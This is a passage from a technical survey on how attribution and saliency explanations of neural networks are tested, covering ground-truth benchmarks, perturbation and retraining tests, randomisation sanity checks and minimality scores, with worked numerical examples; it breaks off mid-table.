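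Heatmaps have helped researchers find problems of this kind, usually in combination with other experiments. *Clever Hans effect in a widely used Alzheimer’s disease MRI dataset* (2025) examined networks that detect the disease from brain scans. Many such systems first use software to remove the skull from the scan, which improves their accuracy. The researchers trained identical networks on full scans, on scans without the skull, and on versions of both reduced to two brightness levels, then compared the networks' accuracy and the similarity of their heatmaps. The published version, *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, concludes that removing the skull steers the networks towards artificially introduced features such as the volume of the brain. The heatmaps alone wouldn't have justified that conclusion, which also depended on the results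 from the two-level images, where most of the contrast within the tissue was lost.

Even when the map is faithful, a high localisation score is weaker evidence than a low one. A high score shows that the network uses something inside the region, but that may not be what the annotator had in mind. Doctors treat a large pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube to drain the air, and in later X-rays the tube can cross the area a radiologist would mark. A network that has learned to detect the tube would score well on those images but could still miss the condition in untreated patients.

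## Can the correct explanation be built into a test?

A mask drawn by a person records where the object is, which may differ from what the network used. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting up the input, the training data or the network so that they know in advance which evidence the network can use. Some designs let them prove that a region had no influence, while others only make it likely that one region had most of the influence.

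### Joining several images into one

The grid pointing game needs class labels but no masks. It joins four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and runs the network on the whole grid. An explanation method then explains the score for one of the four classes. The test measures the share of positive attribution that falls in that class's cell, so a map that spreads its attribution evenly scores 0.25. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, so that each cell would hold strong evidence for its own class and little for the others.

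The network can still use the other cells, though. One of their grids had two kinds of dog in opposite corners, and features of the second dog influenced the score for the first. A faithful map of that score highlights both dogs and loses points for highlighting the second.

Their alternative, DiFull (for "fully disconnected"), removes the possibility:

1. Each of the four images goes through the convolutional layers separately, so no filter ever covers parts of two images.
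2. An ordinary network would now average the feature maps over the whole grid before classifying. DiFull instead gives each cell its own copy of the classifier, which sees only that cell's feature maps.
3. The explanation method produces a map of the whole grid for the score from one cell's classifier.

The top-left classifier's score depends only on the top-left image. Replacing the other three images wouldn't change it, so any attribution to them is provably wrong. Blacking out the other cells wouldn't give this guarantee, because a black patch is still an input and its shape and position can affect the network. Rao and colleagues also put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class.

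The test covered 2,000 attributions per method on VGG19 and ResNet152, convolutional networks with 19 and 152 layers, and results were similar on five other networks. Gradient-based methods were almost perfect, since the derivative of the score with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected pixel doesn't change the score. Grad-CAM and three of its relatives, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, wrongly highlighted both copies of the repeated class. RISE, which covers the image with random masks and records the output, also failed. It credits an irrelevant pixel whenever a mask leaves it visible together with a relevant one.

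Grad-CAM fails because it averages derivatives over the whole feature map. Suppose a feature map with four cells responds to dogs and has an activation of 1 in each of the two corners that contain a dog. The derivative of the top-left score is 0.4 with respect to the top-left cell and 0 with respect to the other three. Grad-CAM averages these to 0.1 and multiplies the whole map by that average, so each dog gets 0.1, and half of the attribution goes to a dog that had no influence on the score. LayerCAM passes the test because it multiplies each activation by the derivative at that position, which gives 0.4 for the top-left dog and 0 for the other.

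Grad-CAM averages derivatives over positions, which loses information when a network treats positions differently, as DiFull's rearranged classifier does. In an ordinary ResNet, the last convolutional layer feeds straight into an average over positions, so every position has the same derivative and Grad-CAM's averaging loses nothing. The DiFull result therefore doesn't show that Grad-CAM fails in the same way on an ordinary ResNet.

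Passing establishes even less, and Rao and colleagues call it only a necessary condition, because DiFull can't check attributions within the target cell. A method could put all its attribution on a random pixel of the correct image and score perfectly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes, but Rao and colleagues could construct an equivalent network in which it gives disconnected pixels high attributions, because its results depend on how the network is implemented as well as on the function it computes.

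### Generated scenes

CLEVR-XAI does not alter the network or the images after training. A program renders 3 to 10 coloured shapes on a grey surface and generates questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The program has each object's outline and the steps needed to answer, so it can derive a mask of the relevant objects from the question. The set has 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object, and 100,000 complex ones. The complex questions come with several masks because there are several defensible ways to define which objects are relevant.

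*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tests a network that answers 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. The table shows the mean share of attribution inside the target object for some of the methods, only on questions the network answered correctly.

| Method | All simple questions | Objects over 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
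| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 |

These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose each method's settings to maximise its score. Integrated Gradients, for example, falls from 0.71 to 0.27 with a black baseline instead of the average colour. LRP's score rises from 0.85 to 0.90 on questions that the network answers with near-total confidence, so a method could score higher on a more confident network without explaining it any better.

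The benchmark assumes that the network relies mainly on the target object. To check this, the researchers looked separately at questions about colour, which is visible only on the object itself. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02, which they took as support for using the same masks for every type of question. The check is reasonable but indirect, since it relies on the methods under test. The network also has to find the target, such as the cyan sphere, which may involve ruling out other objects.

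In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measured what the network uses instead of assuming it. They designed 50 species of artificial bird, each with a unique combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Their program can render the same bird with and without its beak. An image with a missing part would be unlike the training data if the network were trained only on complete birds, so the 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts. For these images, every species that has all the remaining parts counts as a correct label.

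One of their tests removes each part in turn and records how much the class score drops. It then computes the rank correlation $\rho$ between these drops and the attribution within each part, and rescales it to $(1 + \rho)/2$, so that 0.5 means no correlation. Using the drops as the correct answer assumes that the network processes each part separately. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this needn't be true, since one part may substitute for another.

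In this test of 24 combinations of network and method, every method tended to find the important areas but was unreliable about which mattered more. The ranking of methods also changed from one network to another, and the methods that work on any network scored consistently better on VGG16 than on ResNet-50. The best method for one architecture may therefore not be the best for another, even on the same birds.

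### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can also build a test by planting a false clue in the training data. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used hand X-rays labelled by bone age and pasted a hospital tag onto the images of one class, children before puberty. They trained other networks on images with added stripes or a blurred background. The team repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, using a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50.

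To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the clue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with the clue, the network counted as relying on the clue. For a normal network, fewer than 10% could switch, for every class and every clue. This design is strong because it establishes the reliance without using any explanation.

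They then compared heatmaps with a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. The "correct" map highlights the tag and nothing else. For the plain gradient, the averages were:

| Maps compared | Bone age | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network relying on the tag, tagged image, against the correct map | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal network, tagged image, against that same map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
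| The two networks against each other, untagged image | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The gradient highlights the tag nearly as much when the network doesn't rely on it as when it does. On the dogs, the normal network's maps were even closer to the tag-only map. Some of this similarity may come from dark areas that the maps share, but a bright tag is still not safe evidence that a network depends on it. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the attribution methods reliably revealed it.

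The last row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and sees only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give such a user no warning. The similarity is weak by their rule of thumb, so the two networks' maps did differ, but the user has only one network and nothing in its maps points to a tag. Even a perfect attribution would miss the problem, because an untagged image has no tag to highlight, so this isn't necessarily a failure of faithfulness.

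They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Participants who weren't warned about shortcuts gave the defective network a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had received a warning and used TCAV, a method that measures dependence on a concept the user supplies. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) nonetheless argues, using a different measure, that some post-hoc explanations may reveal shortcuts unknown to the user.

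### Features that help without predicting the label

So far, the correct explanation has meant the evidence that the network uses. Some researchers mean the evidence that is related to the label, and the two can differ. Suppose the label $z$ is −1 or 1 and there are two measurements,

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

where $\eta$ is noise unrelated to the label. On its own, $x_2$ predicts the label no better than chance. But the model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z$ is always right, because it uses $x_2$ to cancel the noise in $x_1$. A feature like $x_2$ is a suppressor variable. An X-ray network might use an empty corner of the image this way, to estimate the exposure and correct the brightness of the lungs.

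If $z = -1$ and $\eta = 2$, the input is $(1, 2)$ and the output is −1. With a baseline of zero, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all give 1 to $x_1$ and −2 to $x_2$. The suppressor $x_2$ gets the attribution that is larger in magnitude, which is justified because setting $x_2$ to zero would change the output to 1 and make the prediction wrong.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives how many methods behave on a more general version of this problem. The gradient, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance all give the suppressor some importance. The methods that give it none use the statistics of the data. One takes the covariance between each feature and the output, which for the suppressor here is $\mathrm{Cov}(\eta, z) = 0$.

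Wilming and colleagues call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the label. By that standard the gradient and the others are wrong, even though they describe the model correctly. The covariance is misleading about the model because it hides a feature that every prediction depends on. A test that penalises attributions to suppressors therefore does not measure faithfulness, though it matters to anyone who wants to learn about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that manipulating a suppressor may change the prediction without affecting the real target.

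The derivation covers a linear model with two features. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various methods failed to reject suppressors in simulated data too, but the effect of suppressors in practice is, by the paper's own account, hard to estimate. Suppressors could affect CLEVR-XAI, where the direction of the light varies between scenes. A network might use the grey surface to estimate the lighting before it classifies a colour. A map that highlighted the surface could then be faithful, even though the surface contains no information about the answer.

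### Planted evidence in text

In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave language models lists of examples in which only one example identifies the rule. For instance, "aa" becoming "aaaa" fits both adding two letters and doubling, while "vvv" becoming "vvvvv" fits only adding two. An attribution method succeeds if it gives the example that identifies the rule the highest total attribution score. With ten examples, it would succeed 10% of the time by chance. They tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and counted only cases where the model answered correctly. They first fine-tuned the models on each task, but report that the overall conclusions were the same without fine-tuning.

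Erasing each example in turn generally worked best, and the size of the gradient beat Integrated Gradients. Yet even erasure often missed the planted example. In one task, the correct rule was either to pick the letter at a fixed position or to pick the odd letter out, and erasure found the planted example in only 56.0% of cases on Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model. When Ye and colleagues left out the deciding example, the model was right 98.0% of the time if position was the correct rule and 0.5% of the time otherwise. It used the position rule by default, so it didn't need the planted example in about half the questions. In the task with adding and doubling, its default was much weaker, and erasure succeeded in 92.2% of cases.

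For those questions, the supposedly correct explanation was wrong. This complicates their finding that gradient-based methods tended to do worse on larger models, because if larger models have firmer defaults, the supposedly correct explanation will be wrong for them more often.

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) planted a whole science passage containing the answer in each of 2,000 test items. Each item joins an unrelated piece of a story to the passage, followed by the question. Their score is the share of attribution on the important words of the science passage minus the share on the story. Their own method scores best on all four language models they tested, but the scores don't fit the definition. The method's attributions are never negative and sum to 1, so the difference can't exceed 1, yet the reported values run from 4.25 to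 5.10. Another problem is that a model may not need the passage to answer the question. For example, it probably already knows that photosynthesis happens mainly in leaves.

Researchers can know the correct explanation in advance if they train a model on invented facts. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) does this for a related task, tracing an output to the training documents behind it. The models were fine-tuned on entirely fictitious knowledge, so the researchers knew which documents had supplied each fact. Attribution methods consistently performed worse when several documents contained the same fact or when there were similar but irrelevant documents. Scoring each document by its highest-scoring words instead of the average of all its words added 35 to 72 percentage points to the share of true sources found.

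### From test networks to large ones

These designs differ in how much of the original network they keep:

| Design | Network under test | A failure shows | A pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid pointing game | original, on an unusual input | the map or the network strays outside the cell | the map favours the right cell |
| DiFull | original layers, rearranged classifier | the method credits pixels with no influence | no credit outside the cell; nothing about the inside |
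| CLEVR-XAI | trained on generated scenes | probable error, if the network uses the target object | the map finds the target object |
| FunnyBirds | trained on incomplete birds | disagreement with the effect of removing single parts | agreement with that effect |
| Planted shortcut | trained on altered data | the map misses a known shortcut or raises a false alarm | the map reveals this kind of shortcut |
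| Planted text | original or fine-tuned, on a constructed prompt | error, if the model needed the planted text | the method finds that text |

A failure carries over to a large model if the same cause is present there. Grad-CAM fails on DiFull because of its formula, so the result held across seven convolutional networks. Whether the failure matters for another architecture depends on how that architecture combines information from different positions, and Rao and colleagues did not test vision transformers.

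Passing results are much harder to generalise to other networks. Rao and colleagues found that blurring the maps of one gradient method greatly improved its grid scores on VGG19, but not on a version of VGG19 with batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations between layers. If adding one such step can remove the benefit, a good result on a small network is weak evidence about a network with a different architecture and a hundred times as many parameters. Most of these tests also concentrate the evidence in one place, whereas a network classifying a natural photograph of a cow can use the animal, the grass and perhaps a fence. The fall in performance with redundant documents suggests that tests with concentrated evidence overstate how well the methods work, although that result concerns training data and not parts of an input.

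Planted text is the most promising design for large models because it can work without changing the model. Researchers would have to confirm that the model needs the planted text by deleting it and keeping only the questions whose answers change. But this check favours explanation methods that also work by deleting text, a bias that Ye and colleagues acknowledge in their own tasks.

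## How can an explanation be tested with no annotated region?

For most networks, nobody has drawn masks or planted evidence, so a researcher has only the trained network and its ordinary inputs. The researcher can still test an attribution by checking its consequences. If it gives one patch of a photograph most of the credit for the label "goldfish", replacing that patch should lower the "goldfish" score more than replacing any other patch. Perturbation tests make such changes and compare the results with the attribution. Randomisation tests keep the photograph the same and randomise the network's weights, since an attribution that explains the network should change when the network does.

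### Removing and restoring features

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two tests, deletion and insertion, to score explanations without relying on where people think the evidence is.

Rank the $n$ features of an input from the highest attribution to the lowest. Let $x^{(k)}$ be the input with its top $k$ features set to the baseline, and $z^{(k)}$ the baseline with only those $k$ features restored. Each test plots the output against the share of features changed and takes the area under the curve:

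$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f(x^{(k-1)}) + f(x^{(k)})}{2}, \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f(z^{(k-1)}) + f(z^{(k)})}{2}$$

The output is usually the class probability, so both areas lie between 0 and 1. With a good ranking, the probability falls quickly under deletion and rises quickly under insertion, so a lower deletion score and a higher insertion score are better.

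Several other scores use the same altered inputs. Here $a_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, and $x_{-i}$ is the input with only that feature set to the baseline.

| Score | Definition | Better |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC | $\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n}\big(f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\big)$ | higher |
| Comprehensiveness | $f(x) - f(x^{(k)})$ for a chosen $k$ | higher |
| Sufficiency | $f(x) - f(z^{(k)})$ for a chosen $k$ | lower |
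| IROF | $1 - \text{Deletion}/f(x)$, with superpixels as the features | higher |
| Single-removal correlation | rank correlation between $a_i$ and $f(x) - f(x_{-i})$ | higher |

AOPC is the area over the perturbation curve. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are common in work on text, where $k$ might be a fifth of the words. IROF (iterative removal of features) divides by the original output so that high-confidence and low-confidence predictions count equally. Researchers average it over many images.

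The toy model from the first section shows how the scores work. Its output is $f(x) = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$, the input is $(1,1,1,1)$ and the baseline is zero. The correct ranking is $x_4, x_2, x_1, x_3$. Removing features in that order, or in the reverse order, gives these outputs:

| Ranking | None removed | One | Two | Three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
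| Reversed | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |

For the correct ranking, the average heights over the four steps are 0.8, 0.45, 0.2 and 0.05, so the deletion score is $1.5/4 = 0.375$. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Score | Correct ranking | Reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Insertion | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| AOPC | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Comprehensiveness, $k = 2$ | 0.70 | 0.30 |
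| Sufficiency, $k = 2$ | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| IROF, one feature per superpixel | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Single-removal correlation | 1 | −1 |

A random order would average 0.5 on deletion, and the best possible order for this model scores 0.375. For a model that relied on only one feature, the best possible score would be 0.125, so a deletion score means little unless it is compared with the best possible score for the same model.

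All these scores depend only on how an explanation ranks the features. If the model also includes the product term $0.6\,x_1x_2$, occlusion gives attributions of $(0.8, 0.9, 0.1, 0.4)$ and Integrated Gradients gives $(0.5, 0.6, 0.1, 0.4)$. Both rank the features in the order $x_2, x_1, x_4, x_3$, so every score in the table is the same for both methods.

Infidelity uses the numbers themselves. The tester draws a random change $I$, subtracts it from the input, and compares the fall in output with the fall that the attribution implies:

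$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top a - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose that each change removes one of the four features, chosen at random. Occlusion then scores a perfect 0. Integrated Gradients is wrong by 0.3 for $x_1$ and for $x_2$, so its infidelity is $(0.09 + 0.09)/4 = 0.045$. If the change instead removes all four features at once, the output falls by 1.6. Integrated Gradients implies exactly that and scores 0, whereas occlusion implies 2.2 and scores 0.36. Sarpong and Commey give the general result, which is that the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares fit to whatever changes the tester chose:

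$$a^* = \mathbb{E}_I[II^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_I\big[I\,(f(x) - f(x - I))\big]$$

Low infidelity therefore shows that an attribution describes how the network responds to the input changes used to measure it, but not whether those changes were the right ones to test.

### When the altered image is strange

The toy model gives a sensible output for any numbers, but a neural network trained on real photographs may respond unpredictably to one with a grey hole in it. Such an image is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data. If the probability of "goldfish" falls after the program removes some pixels, those pixels may have been evidence for "goldfish", or the network may just be unreliable on such an unusual image.

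Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained much of the information needed to classify them, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy occurred because they differed from the images it was trained on.

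This matters more because strangeness may not lower every method's score equally. Some methods scatter their highest values over the whole image, so removal produces speckle, while others concentrate them on an object, so removal leaves a single large hole. The network may handle these very differently. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, cite a related result. Researchers who searched directly for the removal order with the largest effect on the prediction found orders that don't reflect how the model works.

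Petsiuk and colleagues knew that the replacement could mislead the network. The network may classify an oval region restored on a plain canvas as a balloon, so they start insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the image. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They describe the aim as fooling the classifier as quickly as possible. This is an odd aim for a test of lost evidence, because a more confusing replacement makes every map look better.

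*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts far from it. This is fair for the first few steps, but deletion ends at an empty image, and the score is the area under the whole curve.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which lets a network get used to the altered images before anyone measures its accuracy:

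1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The more it falls, the better the attribution.

They trained five networks for each method and each level of removal, on ImageNet and on large sets of bird and food photographs. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (which computes a gradient but discards negative values at each layer on the way back) all did worse than removing pixels at random. All three also did no better than a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Two methods did far better than random. Both compute many maps from noisy copies of the image, and one averages the squares of the maps while the other takes their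 variance.

The gradient is unlikely to contain less information about a network than random numbers do, and Cai and colleagues trace much of the result to negative attributions. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest values first, so pixels with large negative values stay in the image, and these often lie on the object. A feature can lower a class's probability even when it raises that class's score. Suppose "kite" and one other class both start at a score of 0, so each has a probability of 50%. A feature that adds 0.5 to "kite" and 1 to the other class lowers the probability of "kite" to 38%. ROAR leaves this feature in place, so the new network can learn from it.

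The deeper problem is that ROAR measures a different network from the one that produced the attributions. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. Their test on artificial data shows how far the two networks can differ. They used a linear model with 16 features that all contained a shared noise $\eta$, but only four also contained the signal that determines the label. As the worst possible explanation, they ranked the other 12 features first. Removing these 12 quickly ruined the model's accuracy without retraining, but when they retrained the model, accuracy held until they began to remove the four informative features.

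Hooker and colleagues take this as evidence that retraining gives the right result. However, the 12 features are suppressor variables. The original model depended on them to cancel the noise $\eta$, which is why its accuracy fell. The retrained model cancels the noise using the four remaining features. ROAR correctly found that the 12 features don't predict the label, but that is a fact about the data. The test without retraining more accurately described what the original model used.

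Redundant evidence causes a similar mismatch. Suppose photographs show both a bird's head and its tail, and either is enough to identify the bird. If the original network relied on the head, a new network trained with the head removed may learn to use the tail. Accuracy then stays high even though the attribution to the head was right.

Retraining can also make the most precise map appear to be one of the worst. If a map outlines a bicycle perfectly, ROAR cuts out a grey hole in the shape of a bicycle, and the new network can learn to recognise the hole.

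Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another way for a score to improve without a better explanation. They altered finished maps with fixed operations that don't use the network or the data, and so can't add information about the network. These operations often improved the ROAR score anyway, and blurrier maps tended to do better across three image datasets. In one example from *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's maps raised its ROAR result to about the level of Grad-CAM. This is probably because a smooth map removes whole regions, whereas a speckled map leaves neighbouring pixels from which a network can infer the missing ones.

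### Filling in the hole

Another approach is to keep the original network and make the altered image look normal. A program can fill the removed region with colours interpolated from its edges, or a generative model can fill it with plausible content.

The score then depends on what the filler produces. Suppose a program estimates the missing $x_4$ in the toy model from the other features and gets 0.9. The output falls by only 0.04 instead of 0.4, so the most important feature looks minor. If a collar and a lead remain in an image, a generative model may paint the dog back in, or it may paint a different animal and add evidence for another class. A fall in the score therefore reflects both the loss of the old pixels and the effect of the new ones.

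Cai and colleagues add that the replacement should match the attribution's baseline. If that baseline is black, a test that replaces pixels with realistic grass measures something else. They also object that generative models prevent precise control over what changes. Interpolation is easier to control, but it doesn't remove the preference for smooth maps. Song and colleagues found the same association with smoothness in ROAD, a variant of ROAR that fills removed pixels from their neighbours.

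### Fine-tuning on incomplete images

As a compromise, researchers can fine-tune the original network instead of training a new one. They briefly continue its training on images with missing parts so that it learns to handle them. The fine-tuned network differs slightly from the one they wanted to explain, but it is much closer to it than a network trained from scratch.

Cai and colleagues go further and freeze everything except the final classifying layer. They use two versions of the test. One keeps only the pixels with the highest attributions and removes the rest, so a good map should preserve accuracy. The other removes the pixels with the largest attributions of either sign, so a good map should destroy it. Both use 10% of the training images. The final score is the area between the two accuracy curves, and a larger area is better. Some of the results on ImageNet are:

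| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Integrated Gradients does well on the convolutional network but almost fails on the transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest two possible causes but don't determine which applies. The output may stay flat along most of the path from the baseline, so most of the gradients are uninformative. Or opposing effects may cancel. For $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the two features are equal everywhere on the path, so the gradient is always zero and both features get zero attribution, even though changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the path off this line, which may be why the method in the last row works on both networks.

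The approach has clear practical advantages, including a hundredfold speed-up over full retraining, but its validation is weaker. Cai and colleagues support the new tests partly on the grounds that they rank Integrated Gradients first on three small datasets, as theory led them to expect. This argument assumes part of what a test of explanations should establish. The tests also replace removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which may give it an advantage. The frozen layers still receive strange images, and a classifying layer trained on masked images might learn to infer the class from the shape of the remaining region.

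Hesse and colleagues avoided changing the network by including incomplete birds in its training from the start. Someone explaining a network already in use can't do this. They can either fine-tune it and test the altered copy, or test the original on images it never learned to handle.

### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, avoided strange images by altering the network instead. In their first test, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down through all the layers, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In their second test, they shuffled the labels of the training data and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network had learned nothing general about what the labels mean, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained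 on the correct labels.

These tests used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing. Maps from the gradient and Grad-CAM changed when layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. These maps look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects, but an edge detector produces very similar pictures without using a network.

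With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and rank correlations between the absolute values of the attributions stayed high. When signs were included, the correlation dropped to about zero almost immediately. The outline remains because the formula multiplies the gradient by $(x_i - x'_i)$, so the image shows through even when the gradient is random.

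The test became popular as a way to rank methods, and Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed why it is unsuitable for that. One common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$, called SSIM, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the "explanation" appears to change as much as anyone could wish. A method that draws random numbers would get a near-perfect score. Among real methods, the measure favours those with noisy maps, such as the gradient.

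Binder and colleagues also found that a faithful map should sometimes change little after randomisation. Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, and if these don't respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the probability that the weaker group contributes more after randomisation is at most about 3%. Many networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed close to their original values, and the explanations correctly did too.

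The test results also depend on the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the original choice of tasks confounded the results. If each picture contains a single object on a plain background, both a trained and a random network may respond mainly to that object. Yona and Greenfeld built pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, both guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient passed.

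Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. The first averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The largest gap in similarity between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so much of it remained. The second abandons similarity and measures how much more complex the map becomes when the entire network is random:

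$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{b} p_b \log p_b$$

Here $e$ and $\hat e$ are the maps before and after randomisation, and $p_b$ is the share of attribution values that fall in the $b$-th bin of a histogram. Pure noise no longer gets the best score, because it is equally complex before and after. But a histogram doesn't record where the values are, so if the bright spot moves from a dog to an empty corner, the score is zero, as if the map hadn't changed. No method consistently scored best across the datasets and networks that Hedström and colleagues tested.

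Whether a map appears to change after randomisation can depend on the measure used to compare the maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports several measures for 28 images before and after full randomisation. For one method, the cosine similarity was 0.963, which suggests that the map hardly changed, but the rank correlation was −0.163. The proportion of top-ranked patches in common was 0.109, close to the roughly 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps with similar values everywhere have a high cosine similarity even if their patch rankings are unrelated, so the cosine similarity was misleading in this case.

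Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a pass-or-fail test. If a map stays the same after all the network's weights are randomised, and the image alone doesn't force it to, the map can't explain what the network learned. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. A method could compute a correct attribution, then swap the left and right halves of the map, and still pass. Passing is therefore at most a necessary condition for faithfulness, and a faithful map can fail when only some of the weights are randomised.

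### Should a good explanation be small?

Perturbation tests can also fail to penalize an explanation for highlighting too much. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) compares two heatmaps for the same picture of a digit. One highlights a compact area, and the other also covers a large area that the network clearly doesn't need. The compact map has an insertion score of 0.981, and the larger one scores slightly higher, at 0.986. Once insertion has restored enough of the digit, the output is close to its maximum and adding irrelevant pixels leaves it there, so the curve doesn't show where the highlighted region ends.

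Singh and colleagues propose a score with an explicit penalty for size, called Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI). It treats pixels with a heatmap value above a threshold $\alpha$ as the explanation. Let $S_{\text{in}}$ be the network's accuracy when it sees only those pixels, and $S_{\text{out}}$ its accuracy when it sees only the others. Let $A_{\text{show}}$ and $A_{\text{hide}}$ be the average accuracies as a program gradually reveals or removes the highlighted pixels, with the others absent. Then

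$$\text{MSI} = \frac{(S_{\text{in}} - S_{\text{out}}) + (A_{\text{show}} - A_{\text{hide}})}{2} - \text{share of the image above } \alpha$$

The compact map scores 0.617 and the bloated one −0.019, which matches most people's impression of them. The difference between $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{out}}$ also helps identify maps that miss evidence. When an image contains several pieces of evidence, each sufficient on its own, a map that finds only one leaves the others in the remainder, so $S_{\text{out}}$ stays high.

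The threshold is a weak point. Singh and colleagues choose the value that gives the highest score for a given model and dataset. Squaring a heatmap with values between 0 and 1 keeps the pixels in the same order, so any score based on order stays the same. But with a threshold of 0.5, a pixel now counts only if its original value was above 0.71. The explanation shrinks, and its MSI can rise with no new information about the network.

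The penalty can also decide which method wins. Singh and colleagues introduce their own explanation method, LAX, a small module trained to produce masks that are compact but still allow a correct prediction. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they report these results for a convolutional network:

| Method | Score before the penalty | Share of image highlighted | MSI |
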